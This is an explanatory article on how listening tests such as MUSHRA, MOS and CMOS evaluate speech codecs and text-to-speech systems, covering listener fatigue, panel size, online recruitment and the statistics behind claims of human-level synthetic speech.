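The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is considering MUSHRA-1S for testing machine-learned additions to Opus. The working draft by Lechler and Wojcicki, dated 23 June 2026, began as their own proposal and was later adopted by the task force's working group on machine-learned codecs. The draft is not a standard, and it expires on 25 December 2026 unless they renew it.

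The draft uses MUSHRA-1S for clean speech, with 100 clips from 100 speakers, including children and people with a range of English accents. For recordings that already contain noise, echo or several people talking at once, it uses degradation category rating, in which listeners rate how much worse the processed clip is than the original. The draft uses MUSHRA-1S because developers can keep adding systems without affecting the old scores, and because pages with few clips tire untrained listeners less. According to the draft, MUSHRA-1S is slightly less sensitive than ordinary MUSHRA to very small differences.

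The untouched recordings scored 98.3, Opus at 6 kilobits per second scored 24.0, and three versions of Opus at 9 kilobits per second scored 56.2, 70.2 and 85.4. A developer could use these published scores to interpret the 60.6 for DRED at about 1,770 bits per second. Two retrained versions of DRED at similar rates both scored 61.4. The margins of error are 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the difference is not evidence that retraining changed the quality.

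At lower rates the retrained versions scored 53.0 and 50.4, against 62.3 for the existing one. They also used about a tenth fewer bits, so retraining may not be the only cause of their lower scores.

Tests with the same anchor and reference can still use different listeners. Lechler and Wojcicki warn that scores may differ considerably between online recruitment platforms and between the filters used to select listeners. A laboratory that recruits elsewhere can't simply add its codec to the table, even if it uses the same 100 clips.

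### Leaving the anchors out

Many TTS researchers drop the anchors, as Matano and colleagues do in Taut-MUSHRA, and have listeners rate only the systems, perhaps with a human recording. There is a reasonable case for this, because muffled speech is a poor standard for judging synthesis and TTS researchers haven't agreed on another. Two anchors also take up two of the 12 places on a page, and listeners spend time rating clips that the researchers aren't studying.

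Leaving out the anchors also narrows the range of quality in the test, which should help listeners tell similar systems apart. An experimenter who only wants to know whether A is better than B loses little except a way to catch listeners who give high scores to obviously bad clips.

Scores are harder to interpret without an anchor because the weakest system marks the bottom of the range. If four excellent systems share a page, the worst may score 40, and a reader who takes that number at face value will think it mediocre. If another laboratory tests different systems, the two tests have no clip in common from which to judge how far the scale has moved.

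An older TTS system might be a better anchor than a muffled recording or no anchor, because its faults resemble those of newer systems and a laboratory can reuse its clips. The organizers of the 2009 Blizzard Challenge included three systems from earlier years as benchmarks for this reason. Such an anchor would eventually need replacing, since after a few years every new system may be so much better that the old one no longer helps to separate them. Researchers could ease the change by including both the old and new anchors in tests for a while, so that readers can compare their scores.

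## Listeners: fatigue, screening and numbers

A score depends on the listeners as well as the clips. Listeners get tired, lose track when a page has too many clips, and change their standards as they hear more. Two groups can also rank the same clips differently.

### Fatigue, overload and drift

Three separate problems can affect listeners, though researchers often call them all "fatigue". Fatigue in the strict sense is a loss of attention over a session. Overload happens when a page holds more clips than a listener can keep in mind, even if the listener is rested. Drift is a change in the listener's standards, for example when a faint buzz stops bothering them after half an hour.

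| | How it shows in the scores | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Scores for repeated clips agree less and less as the session goes on | Short sessions with breaks |
| Overload | Scores for the same clip scatter more on crowded pages, even early in the session | Fewer clips per page |
| Drift | Scores rise or fall together, while the order of the clips stays much the same | Practice on the full range of quality, and a random order of pages |

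An experimenter can tell them apart by repeating a page. Suppose a listener scores four clips at the start of a session and again an hour later:

| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 | 62.5 |
| Second time, if the listener has become more lenient | 46 | 61 | 76 | 91 | 68.5 |
| Second time, if the listener is tired | 58 | 47 | 79 | 66 | 62.5 |

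The lenient listener scored every clip 6 points higher the second time, which left the ranking of the clips unchanged. The tired listener ranked the clips differently, with individual scores moving up or down by an average of 13.5 points. Because the tired listener's overall average stayed the same, a researcher who compares only averages will notice the lenient listener's drift but not the tired listener's fatigue.

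Tired listeners may also stop using the ends of the scale, which narrows the gaps between systems. In a CMOS test they may answer "about the same" without listening closely, which makes synthetic speech seem closer to human speech than it is. For example, if a system's true CMOS against a recording is -0.3 and listeners do this on a third of the pairs, the measured CMOS will be -0.2.

### How long a listener stays reliable

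Schatz, Egger and Masuch (2012), in *The Impact of Test Duration on User Fatigue and Reliability*, measured tiredness in three laboratory studies using a questionnaire, eye blinks and heart activity. After 90 minutes of active testing, participants showed measurable fatigue, but their ratings were still reliable. The researchers recommend staying within 90 minutes. Their participants switched between audio, video and web tasks, which is probably less monotonous than scoring the same sentence in eight versions, so the limit for a MUSHRA test may be lower.

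Most laboratories stop well before 90 minutes. In a test of noise-removal software, *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task* (2024), each listener heard 160 clips three times, rating the voice, the background noise and the overall quality in turn. The researchers split these 480 ratings into four sessions of about 20 minutes, which left about ten seconds per rating. *A time-scale modification dataset with subjective quality labels* (2020), which collected ratings of sped-up and slowed-down audio, also capped sessions at 20 minutes.

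*ODAQ* (2024), a public collection of audio clips with listeners' scores, used a long MUSHRA test. Each listener worked through three sessions of ten pages and was strongly advised to take long breaks between sessions. The ITU's screening rule removed only two of the 28 listeners. The remaining 26, who had an average of nearly 13 years' professional experience with audio, each gave eight scores per page, for a total of 6,240. Experts in a good listening room can therefore pass screening even when the pages are demanding and the test is long.

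These limits are based more on custom than on measurement. A direct test would give different listeners sessions of different lengths and compare the quality of their ratings. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* did this in language testing, with 72 raters marking about 14,000 recorded answers from a spoken English exam under four combinations of shift and session length. There seems to be no equivalent study for MUSHRA or CMOS.

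Response time is easy for software to record, but it is an ambiguous sign of fatigue. Voran, a researcher at a US government telecommunications laboratory, let listeners rate speech clips as soon as they had made up their minds and found that they worked faster as the test went on, which could mean boredom or practice. Listeners also took less time to reject a clip than to approve one, so a fast response may only mean that the clip was bad.

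### How standards drift

There is some direct evidence of drift, although not from MUSHRA. *Effects of Test Duration in Subjective Listening Tests* reports that people's ratings of computer-generated environmental sounds rose slightly but significantly towards the end of a long test. A second test, of wind noise inside cars, gave similar results. The researchers suggest that listeners had got used to the faults.

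The closest evidence for synthetic speech comes from *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations* (2023), which covers both MOS and preference tests. Finkelstein, Camp and Clark found that individual raters' behaviour changes over time, which adds noise that the usual confidence interval leaves out. Preference tests, like CMOS, ask raters to compare two clips, so pairing clips evidently does not keep a rater's behaviour constant.

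The bias caused by a drift in scores depends on the test design. If scores rise steadily by 4 points over an ACR test that uses a 100-point scale, a system whose clips all come in the last quarter gains 3 points over one whose clips all come in the first, and this gain is unrelated to their quality. Random order removes that advantage on average, and putting all the systems on one MUSHRA page removes most of it.

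Neither remedy works if listeners get used to one kind of fault. Suppose codec A sounds dull, codec B sounds metallic, and the metallic ring bothers people less after 20 minutes. B will then gain on A during the test, even though listeners always rate both on the same page. The researcher can check for this by comparing A's lead over B on the first half of the pages with its lead on the second half.

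Practice at the start of a session can prevent another kind of drift. In the pilot for *Physiology-Informed Audio Quality and Listening Effort Estimation* (2026), listeners' ratings drifted towards extremes that never occurred in the clips. The researchers then began each session with example clips of every type of fault and level of quality. They also had listeners track moving targets on a screen to keep them engaged, an unusual step that might distract them from the sound.

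### How many clips fit on a page

The ITU's limit of 12 clips per page is meant for experienced listeners. To check whether listeners were overloaded, Varadhan and colleagues included one of their systems twice on pages of seven clips. The two copies averaged 68.99 and 68.47. If listeners had scored carelessly depending on the clips' position on the page, the copies could easily have ended up further apart.

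This is decent evidence against overload at seven clips, but averages can hide overload. Suppose overloaded listeners misjudge each copy by a random amount with a standard deviation of 15 points. One listener's two scores would then typically differ by about 21 points (15 × √2), yet over 1,000 pages the averages would differ by only about 0.7. The size of the gap between the two copies on each page is a better measure, because random errors don't cancel when these sizes are averaged. Comparing it on pages of seven and 12 clips would show whether the ITU's limit suits ordinary listeners.

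Lechler and colleagues assume that 12 clips on one page are unmanageable for non-experts who take the test online, and advise at most six. They base this on their own experience and call for research to establish the limit. Their test page had six clips to score: four codecs, the hidden reference and one anchor.

They also made the pages easier by using clips that averaged 6.4 seconds, below the ITU's recommended 10 to 12, and by removing the looping function because non-experts use it less. A listener could play all six clips once in under 40 seconds, while 12 clips of 10 seconds would take two minutes. But testing more than four codecs means splitting them over several pages, and each score then depends on which other codecs share the page.

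It is unclear whether shorter clips change the scores. In a master's thesis, *Assessing the relationship between stimulus duration and Mean Opinion Score*, Hongell (2024) played three synthetic voices at four clip lengths and found no statistically significant effect on the MOS. But the estimated effect was fairly large, which suggests that the test was too small to settle the question.

### How many listeners a test needs

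Many researchers use too few listeners. Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter (2015), in *Are we using enough listeners?*, tabulated 46 MOS and preference tests from speech synthesis papers at Interspeech 2014, a large annual conference on speech technology. Eighteen of the tests had ten listeners or fewer, and another ten had between 11 and 20.

They then estimated how many listeners would have been enough, using data from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge. Three groups had taken part: 50 paid native speakers in soundproof booths, 92 online volunteers and 52 speech experts, also online. They used resampling, repeatedly drawing smaller panels at random from these groups and checking whether each panel ranked the 11 systems in the same order as all 194 listeners had.

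With 30 paid listeners, the rank correlation with the full ranking was above 0.98. The volunteers' rankings were less accurate, and the same number of volunteers separated fewer systems. The experts separated many pairs of systems, but their naturalness rankings showed only about average agreement with everyone else's. An expert panel may hear faults clearly and still weigh them differently from the public.

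Wester and colleagues recommend at least 30 listeners and at least 150 ratings per system, and considerably more of both for online tests. They acknowledge that their method makes large panels look better than they are, because the small panel's ratings are also part of the full data it is compared with.

Varadhan and colleagues did a similar calculation for MUSHRA. About 20 listeners were enough for a rank correlation above 0.9 with the full panel, and adding listeners helped more than adding sentences. MUSHRA needs fewer listeners than a MOS test, which makes sense because they hear the systems side by side. But the clips in that study differed widely in quality, with average scores from about 20 to 85 in Tamil, and a panel large enough to rank them may be too small to separate two systems a point apart.

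A simple formula shows why extra listeners usually help more than extra sentences. Listeners differ in taste, so A's true lead over B is larger for some people than for others. If T is the standard deviation of that lead across people, and E is the standard deviation of the random error on a single page, then the standard error of A's average lead is

√(T² / n + E² / (n × k))

where n is the number of listeners and k is the number of pages each one completes. Let T be 8 points and E be 15, and let the experimenter pay for 600 pages in total:

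| Listeners | Pages each | Standard error of A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 10 | 1.2 |

The cost is about the same in every row, but the standard error falls by more than half. With ten listeners, it would still be 2.5 even if each scored a thousand pages, because extra pages only measure the same ten people's tastes more precisely. Finkelstein and colleagues also found that giving each rater fewer tasks makes results more reproducible at no extra cost. Fewer tasks also leave listeners less time to get tired.

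The formula leaves out differences between sentences, which can matter a great deal. If a TTS system reads most sentences well but occasionally garbles a name, a test needs many sentences to expose the fault. In the Blizzard data, groups of listeners who had heard a system read different sentences gave it noticeably different scores. Thirty people rating the same five sentences would give a precise score for those five, but it might not hold for other sentences.

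The number of listeners needed also depends on how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect. A panel needs roughly 7.85 × S² / D² listeners to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of D points at the usual 0.05 threshold, where S is the standard deviation of the listeners' personal average leads. With the values above and 20 pages per listener, S is about 8.7, so the panel would need about 37 listeners to detect a 4-point lead, 148 for 2 points and 591 for 1 point. A panel of 20 is therefore large enough to compare a good codec with a poor one, but far too small to reliably detect the narrow gaps between leading systems.

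### Running MUSHRA online

Few laboratories can find 148 experienced listeners, so researchers recruit through websites where people do small tasks for pay. Lechler and colleagues compared two of these sites, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, by running the same MUSHRA test on both and with in-house experts, who listened in a quiet place on wired headphones. They repeated each online test several months later.

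They screened the online listeners at four points:

1. To enter, people needed a success rate above 97% on at least 100 earlier tasks. On Prolific they also had to have English as their first language and no hearing difficulties.
2. Before rating, they answered questions about their headphones, their tiredness and their last listening test, picked out spoken digits from noise, and scored a practice page.
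3. During the test, software checked the scores as they arrived. Those who passed could complete up to three blocks, which the researchers suggest as the maximum to avoid fatigue.
4. Afterwards, the researchers dropped anyone who too often scored the anchor above the hidden reference, or gave everything except the anchor the same score. The limit was a fifth of the pages in a block.

The last rule is less strict than the ITU's, which excludes people who score the hidden reference below 90 too often. A listener who gives the reference 80, the codecs 60 to 75 and the anchor 20 would fail the ITU's rule but pass this one. The looser rule suits online listeners, who may not use the top of the scale but can still rank clips.

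The check during the test was stricter because, like the practice page, it required listeners to rank the reference highest. In a TTS test, listeners who preferred a synthetic voice to the recording would therefore get fewer pages to rate.

| | Correlation with the experts, both runs | Correlation between the two runs | Responses per clip for stable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.98 | About 15 |
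| MTurk | 0.89 and 0.90 | 0.99 | About 25 |

Both online panels ranked the codecs in the same order as the experts. The Prolific scores were also close to the experts' scores, while the MTurk scores bunched towards the top of the scale and differed most from the experts' for codecs of middling quality. MTurk's two runs agreed almost perfectly, so repeating a test with the same kind of listeners can't reveal this kind of error.

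Noise in the expert scores may account for part of the gap between the online listeners and the experts. Only four to six experts scored each clip, so no panel could have matched their averages perfectly. This noise does not explain the difference between the platforms, since Lechler and colleagues compared both with the same expert scores.

A test of 40 sentences needs 600 completed pages on Prolific, at 15 responses per sentence, and 1,000 on MTurk, at 25. If a block holds four pages of six clips, one person can complete at most 12 pages, so the test needs at least 50 people on Prolific and 84 on MTurk. Both numbers are well above the panel sizes that Wester and colleagues found in most papers.

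### The same clips with different listeners

Adding listeners does not make up for choosing the wrong ones. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023), in *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, ran more than ten MOS tests on the same 200 clips and changed only the listeners or their instructions. The clips were 50 sentences, each read by a person and by three TTS systems (Tacotron 2, FastSpeech 2 and VITS). Nine people rated each clip in each test.

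VITS scored highest of the three systems with each group of listeners below, but its distance from the human recordings varied enormously:

| Listeners | VITS | Human recordings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk, good work record, any country | 3.74 | 3.74 | 0.00 |
| MTurk, India | 4.10 | 4.15 | 0.05 |
| MTurk, US | 3.79 | 3.87 | 0.08 |
| MTurk, passed a listening test | 3.96 | 4.16 | 0.20 |
| University students in Taiwan | 3.46 | 3.76 | 0.30 |
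| MTurk, UK | 3.17 | 3.71 | 0.54 |
| Prolific, US | 3.12 | 4.12 | 1.00 |

A developer who used the first panel could report that VITS had matched human speech, but the last panel's ratings of the same clips put the two a full point apart. Nationality can't explain the difference between the American MTurk and Prolific rows, whose listeners answered the same question. The Prolific test had only nine listeners, each of whom rated all 200 clips, against 90 on MTurk, so some of the gap may reflect the tastes of nine people. But the MTurk ratings all fell between 3.73 and 3.87, which fits the weaker discrimination that Lechler and colleagues saw on the same platform.

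The listening test in the fourth row had ten pairs, each with a human recording and a synthetic clip of the same sentence. Ninety workers, all with good work records, chose the more natural clip in each pair. More than half showed no consistent preference for the recording, and only the 29 who chose it more than seven times went on to the MOS test. Someone guessing every time had about a 5% chance of passing. If all 90 had guessed, only four or five would be expected to pass, so most of the 29 could evidently hear a difference.

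The filter also reversed the order of the other two systems. FastSpeech 2 led Tacotron 2 by 3.70 to 3.61 before filtering and trailed by 3.17 to 3.51 afterwards. The filtered panel may have listened more carefully. But like the ITU's screening rule, the filter favours the recordings, because only people who preferred them passed. Four of the ten pairs also used FastSpeech 2, against three for each of the others, so the filter slightly favoured people who noticed that system's faults.

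Chiang and colleagues also varied the instructions, recruiting a new group on Prolific each time. VITS ranked first when the scale had only its basic labels and when the question was about distortion, but it fell behind Tacotron 2 when the labels described naturalness. When the instructions listed fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise, VITS came last, though its score of 2.95 was practically the same as FastSpeech 2's 2.96. Each group had only nine people, so the instructions may not fully explain these differences. The groups with the two most specific sets of instructions took 52 minutes to rate the 200 clips, compared with 32 minutes for the group with the basic labels, so more specific instructions also made the test longer and more tiring.

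Readers of most papers can't tell which kind of panel produced a score. Chiang and colleagues checked 80 speech synthesis papers from Interspeech 2022 that reported a MOS test:

| Detail | Papers that left it out, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Total number of clips each person rated | 72 |
| Where the listeners lived | 71 |
| How the researchers chose listeners or handled invalid answers | 68 |
| Where they recruited the listeners | 62 |
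| The instructions | 51 |
| How many people rated each clip | 51 |
| Whether the listeners were native speakers | 49 |

About a third of the papers did not report the number of listeners, and none gave enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the test under the same conditions.

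## Claims of human-level speech and the statistics behind them

In the tests by Chiang and colleagues, VITS scored anywhere from the same as human recordings to a full point lower, depending on who was listening. Even so, TTS developers often cite a single listening test as evidence that their system has reached "human level" or "human parity". Minixhofer and colleagues looked at 13 systems from 2022 to 2024 that had a research paper. Three of the papers reported a MOS or CMOS within 0.05 of the human recordings, and four reported a score above that range.

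### A rule for human-level speech

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Speech*, tried to give the claim a precise meaning. They work at Microsoft, and they introduced the rule together with a TTS system called NaturalSpeech. By their definition, a system achieves human-level quality on a test set if its quality scores do not differ significantly from those of the matching human recordings. They judge this with a CMOS test that meets three conditions:

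- More than 20 native speakers compare each synthetic clip with the recording of the same sentence.
- The test covers at least 50 sentences.
- The average CMOS is close to 0, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives a p-value above 0.05.

The Wilcoxon test ranks the ratings by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative ratings separately. Suppose six listeners give +1, +1, +1, -1, -2 and -2. The four ratings of size 1 share ranks 1 to 4, so each gets 2.5, and the two ratings of size 2 share ranks 5 and 6, so each gets 5.5. The ranks of the positive ratings total 7.5 and those of the negative ratings total 13.5. If listeners had no overall preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 53% of the time, so the p-value is 0.53. The usual version of the test discards ratings of 0.

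Tan and colleagues applied the rule to their own copies of four earlier systems and then to NaturalSpeech. All five were trained on LJSpeech, a public dataset of about 24 hours of one narrator reading audiobooks. Each test used 50 sentences and 20 judges, one fewer than the rule requires.

| System | MOS, system and recordings | p-value for MOS | CMOS against recordings | p-value for CMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
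| FastSpeech 2 | 4.32 and 4.52 | 0.00001 | -0.30 | 5 × 10^-20 |
| Glow-TTS | 4.33 and 4.52 | 0.000001 | -0.23 | 9 × 10^-17 |
| Grad-TTS | 4.37 and 4.52 | 0.013 | -0.23 | 1 × 10^-11 |
| VITS | 4.49 and 4.52 | 0.24 | -0.19 | 0.0003 |
| NaturalSpeech | 4.56 and 4.58 | 0.71 | -0.01 | 0.69 |

The VITS results show why CMOS is useful. From the MOS results alone, a developer could have announced that VITS had matched human speech, but listeners who heard the clips in pairs preferred the human recordings. Some of the difference between the two results may come from the MOS analysis, which treated the ratings of VITS and of the recordings as two unrelated groups. This makes a test less sensitive if the same people rated both.

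Tan and colleagues also compared the four older systems directly with NaturalSpeech. The scores were -0.33, -0.26, -0.24 and -0.20, almost the same as against the recordings. This supports the claim of human-level quality, because if listeners had heard a large difference between NaturalSpeech and the recordings, the two sets of scores should have differed by about that much.

### Later claims

The next two well-known claims used different standards. Li, Han and colleagues (2023) reported in *StyleTTS 2* that their system surpassed the LJSpeech recordings and matched those in VCTK, a collection of short clips from 109 native English speakers with various accents. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) claimed in *VALL-E 2* that their system was the first to reach human parity when imitating an unfamiliar voice from a short sample.

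| System | Recordings | Sentences | CMOS | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalSpeech | LJSpeech | 50 | -0.01 | 0.69 |
| StyleTTS 2 | LJSpeech | 80 | +0.28 | 0.021 |
| StyleTTS 2 | VCTK | 80 | -0.02 | 0.63 |
| VALL-E 2 | LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 40 | +0.033 | Not reported |
| VALL-E 2, three-second voice sample | VCTK | 60 | +0.207 | Not reported |

The StyleTTS 2 scores come from a scale of -6 to +6, so their size cannot be compared with that of the other scores. Applied literally, the NaturalSpeech rule counts StyleTTS 2 as human-level on VCTK but not on LJSpeech, where it scored significantly better than the recordings. The rule makes no exception for systems that differ from the recordings by being better.

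StyleTTS 2 beat NaturalSpeech by 1.07 and the recordings by 0.28 on the same scale. If NaturalSpeech were level with the recordings, the two margins should have been about equal. Preference margins don't always add up, but the mismatch suggests that these listeners would have put NaturalSpeech well below the recordings. The listeners were American workers on MTurk, and the NaturalSpeech developers had supplied the clips.

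For VALL-E 2, "human parity" means scoring above the recordings on naturalness, similarity to the speaker's voice, and how accurately a program can transcribe the words. The naturalness requirement is only that the average CMOS be above 0, which a system exactly as good as the recordings would meet half the time by chance. A second version of VALL-E 2, which generates two steps of speech at once, scored -0.167 on LibriSpeech, so the claim for that dataset also depends on the version.

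The VCTK result is weaker than it looks. The older VALL-E also outscored the VCTK recordings, by 0.028 to 0.144, although it scored 0.268 below the LibriSpeech recordings. VALL-E 2 did not beat the VCTK recordings on similarity. Its best score with a three-second voice sample tied them at 4.47, and its best with a ten-second sample was 4.26, against 4.74 for the recordings.

The LibriSpeech result was not stable either. In the MELLE developers' test, VALL-E 2 scored -0.085.

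### An independent check

The test by Minixhofer and colleagues included all seven systems whose papers had reported matching or beating the recordings. Listeners compared each system with four kinds of recordings: clean audiobooks, noisy audiobooks, YouTube videos and children talking.

| System | Score in its own paper | CMOS, all four kinds | CMOS, clean audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2-TTS | Level with recordings | -0.23 ± 0.18 | -0.02 ± 0.18 |
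| HierSpeech++ | Level | -0.86 ± 0.24 | -0.91 ± 0.20 |
| NaturalSpeech 2 | Level | -1.42 ± 0.21 | -1.35 ± 0.24 |
| F5-TTS | Above | -0.34 ± 0.18 | -0.17 ± 0.13 |
| MaskGCT | Above | -0.17 ± 0.17 | -0.36 ± 0.17 |
| ParlerTTS | Above | -1.19 ± 0.18 | -1.02 ± 0.15 |
| StyleTTS 2 | Above | -0.66 ± 0.23 | -0.81 ± 0.19 |
| Vevo | Below | +0.08 ± 0.18 | +0.10 ± 0.18 |

All seven averaged below the recordings. Vevo was the only system in the test with a positive average, and its own paper had placed it below human speech.

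The test conditions differed from those of the original experiments. Every system had to imitate a speaker from a sample, whereas the LJSpeech result for StyleTTS 2 used a version trained on a single voice. Other people had rebuilt NaturalSpeech 2 and E2-TTS from the published descriptions, and the researchers warn that the change that let ParlerTTS imitate voices may have made it worse. But the claims held up poorly even on clean audiobooks, the easiest material. Only E2-TTS came close to its reported score there, and its margin is still wide enough to allow a gap as large as VITS's.

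Developers still lack a common standard. Four years after the NaturalSpeech rule, *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes subjective evaluation as "far from being a 'solved problem'".

### When a test finds no difference

A p-value above 0.05 may only mean that the test was too weak to detect a difference, so the ITU asks MUSHRA experimenters to show that their test was sensitive enough.

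The NaturalSpeech rule requires a minimum number of judges and sentences, but it doesn't require evidence that the test can detect a real difference. Anything that makes ratings noisier, such as cheap headphones or bored listeners, also makes the rule easier to satisfy. A developer who wants to show that a system equals human speech therefore has no reason to run a careful test, unlike one who wants to show that a new system beats an old one.

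How much a test can miss depends on how the ratings scatter. Suppose 20 listeners each compare a new system with recordings of the same 50 sentences. The 1,000 ratings average -0.01, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of

-0.01 ± 1.96 × 1.2 / √1000 = -0.01 ± 0.07

By this calculation, the system is at most 0.08 worse than the recordings, far less than VITS's 0.19. But the formula assumes that the 1,000 ratings are unrelated, and they aren't. If the system mispronounces a name in one sentence, all 20 ratings of that sentence will probably be lower. If one listener dislikes the narrator's voice, all 50 of that listener's ratings will reflect it.

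The variance of the ratings is 1.2², or 1.44. Suppose 0.20 of it comes from differences between sentences, 0.05 from differences between listeners, and the remaining 1.19 from everything else. The variance of the average is then

0.20 / 50 + 0.05 / 20 + 1.19 / 1000 = 0.0040 + 0.0025 + 0.0012 = 0.0077

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.088, so the 95% interval is -0.01 ± 0.17, or -0.18 to +0.16. A gap like VITS's is only just outside it. Differences between sentences make up 14% of the scatter in the ratings but over half of the uncertainty in the average, because there are only 50 sentences. Recruiting 1,000 listeners instead of 20 would narrow the interval only to about ±0.125.

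Experimenters don't know these variances in advance, but they can estimate the uncertainty with clustered standard errors:

1. Subtract the overall average from every rating.
2. For each sentence, add up the resulting differences and square the total. Add the squares for all the sentences and divide by 1,000².
3. Do the same for each listener, and then for each individual rating.
4. Add the sentence and listener results and subtract the result for individual ratings, which would otherwise count twice.

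In the example, these come to about 0.0052 + 0.0039 - 0.0014, which is the same 0.0077. With only 20 listeners, the estimate is rough and tends to be too small.

Tan and colleagues probably treated the ratings as independent. A Wilcoxon test on the averages for 50 sentences can't give a p-value below about 2 × 10^-15, even if the recordings score higher on every sentence. They report p-values of 9 × 10^-17 and 5 × 10^-20, so they must have tested more than 50 numbers, presumably the individual ratings.

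This mistake does not make the rule easier to pass. The table shows how often a system would pass in the invented test, using a simple test of the average in place of the Wilcoxon test:

| Analysis | Margin of error | A truly equal system passes | A system that is truly 0.19 worse passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats all 1,000 ratings as independent | ±0.07 | 60% | 9% |
| Allows for shared sentences and listeners | ±0.17 | 95% | 42% |

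An experimenter who ignores the shared sentences will mistake an unlucky choice of sentences for a real difference in 40% of tests on systems that are as good as the recordings, and will fail those systems. Correcting the analysis fixes that problem, but a system with the same gap as VITS then passes 42% of the time. The better analysis makes it easier to claim human-level speech because a system passes when the test is too uncertain to detect a difference.

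Smaller tests are easier still to pass. With the same variances and the corrected analysis, the chances for a system that is truly 0.19 worse than the recordings are:

| Sentences | Listeners | Ratings | Margin of error | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | ±0.38 | 83% |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | ±0.28 | 74% |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | ±0.17 | 42% |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | ±0.12 | 13% |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | ±0.09 | 2% |

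The minimum sizes in the NaturalSpeech rule would exclude the first two tests. A developer who ignored those minimums and ran the smallest test could probably report "no significant difference from human speech" for a system that listeners can tell is worse.

### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the system matches the recordings. The experimenter first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then has to show that the true difference is smaller. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, which must reject both the possibility that the system is worse than the recordings by the margin or more and the possibility that it is better by that much. At the 0.05 threshold, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero.

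Suppose the margin is 0.10. In the example, the two analyses give opposite answers:

| Analysis | 90% interval | Inside -0.10 to +0.10? |
|---|---|---|
| Treats all ratings as independent | -0.07 to +0.05 | Yes |
| Allows for shared sentences and listeners | -0.15 to +0.13 | No |

In an equivalence test, treating the ratings as independent favours the developer, because it narrows the confidence interval and so makes the system more likely to pass. The result is only meaningful if the analysis accounts for ratings that share sentences or listeners.

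With the correct analysis, even a CMOS of exactly 0 would fail to demonstrate equality to within 0.10, because the confidence interval is about 0.29 wide and the permitted range is only 0.20. The experimenter would need more data, and the failure would not show that the system is worse than the recordings.

A larger test could settle the question. If 200 listeners each rated 30 sentences from a pool of 300, the test would collect 6,000 ratings, 20 for each sentence. With the same variances, a system truly equal to the recordings would have about an 82% chance of passing. At 25 seconds a rating, each listener would need less than 15 minutes. Most of the improvement comes from adding sentences and listeners, since collecting more ratings from the original 20 listeners on the same 50 sentences would hardly help.

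There is no standard margin, and a developer could pass easily by choosing 0.5. An experiment by Tan and colleagues gives some guidance. They removed parts of NaturalSpeech one at a time, and listeners compared each weakened version with the full system. The CMOS fell by between 0.06 and 0.12, and the researchers treated each fall as evidence that the part was useful. If a drop of 0.06 counts as a real loss of quality when it is used to justify a design choice, 0.10 is already a generous margin for declaring a system equal to a person.

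Many developers care only whether their system is worse than human speech. They could use a non-inferiority test, which keeps only the lower limit of an equivalence test. A system that listeners prefer to the recordings would then correctly pass.

A larger test does not remove bias. Minixhofer and colleagues included human recordings among the systems that listeners compared with human recordings. The correct score is 0, since both clips are real, but the measured scores were 0.00 for clean audiobooks, -0.10 for noisy ones, -0.08 for YouTube videos and +0.18 ± 0.09 for children's speech. The score for children's speech is nearly as large as VITS's gap and probably not due to chance alone. Including such a control in every test would show whether a margin of 0.10 is realistic for that set of listeners, and would need only a few extra ratings.

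### Which recordings does the system have to match?

Even the strictest statistics don't help if the human recordings are noisy and therefore easy to beat. In the independent test, StyleTTS 2 scored +0.38 ± 0.23 against the noisy audiobooks and -0.81 ± 0.19 against the clean ones. The noisy recordings had a MOS of 3.35 and the clean ones 3.72. A developer who tested only on the noisy books could have reported that StyleTTS 2 had surpassed human speech.

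Some LJSpeech recordings also have strange rhythms, and Tan and colleagues mention in a footnote that they let the judges exclude those recordings. Without the exclusion, NaturalSpeech scored +0.09 instead of -0.01, so this step made the comparison harder for their own system. Choosing which recordings to keep can therefore shift a CMOS by 0.10, half of VITS's gap. Experimenters should choose the recordings before anyone rates them, and preferably the people choosing shouldn't know how the systems performed.

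The results for VITS on LJSpeech vary even more:

| Test | Measure | VITS compared with the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | MOS | -0.03 |
| Tan and colleagues | CMOS | -0.19 |
| Li and colleagues | MOS | -0.47 |
| Varadhan and colleagues | CMOS | 0.02 ± 0.12 |

Under the NaturalSpeech rule, VITS was not human-level in 2022, but it would pass on the CMOS from Varadhan and colleagues' later English test. The interval for that later score runs from -0.10 to +0.14, which excludes the earlier -0.19. VITS may not have been identical each time, since Tan and colleagues made their own copy and Li and colleagues used the version its developers released. The listeners and sentences also differed, and the excluded recordings may explain part of the gap between the two CMOS results. Whether a system counts as human-level on LJSpeech depends on the particular test.

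Testing sentences in isolation can also favor synthetic speech. A narrator reads each sentence to fit the one before it. If the previous line of a story was "Who took the train?", the narrator will stress the name in "Maria took the train". A listener who hears only the answer may find that stress odd and prefer a synthetic voice with a neutral reading, although the neutral reading would sound wrong in the story.

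Li and colleagues suspect that StyleTTS 2 beat the LJSpeech recordings but only tied with those from VCTK because listeners heard LJSpeech's audiobook fragments out of context, whereas VCTK's sentences stand alone. They also suggest that listeners may rate human speech lower because it varies more than synthetic speech. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the two collections also differ in speakers and recording quality. An experimenter could test the first by playing the preceding sentence to half the listeners and checking whether they rate the recordings higher.

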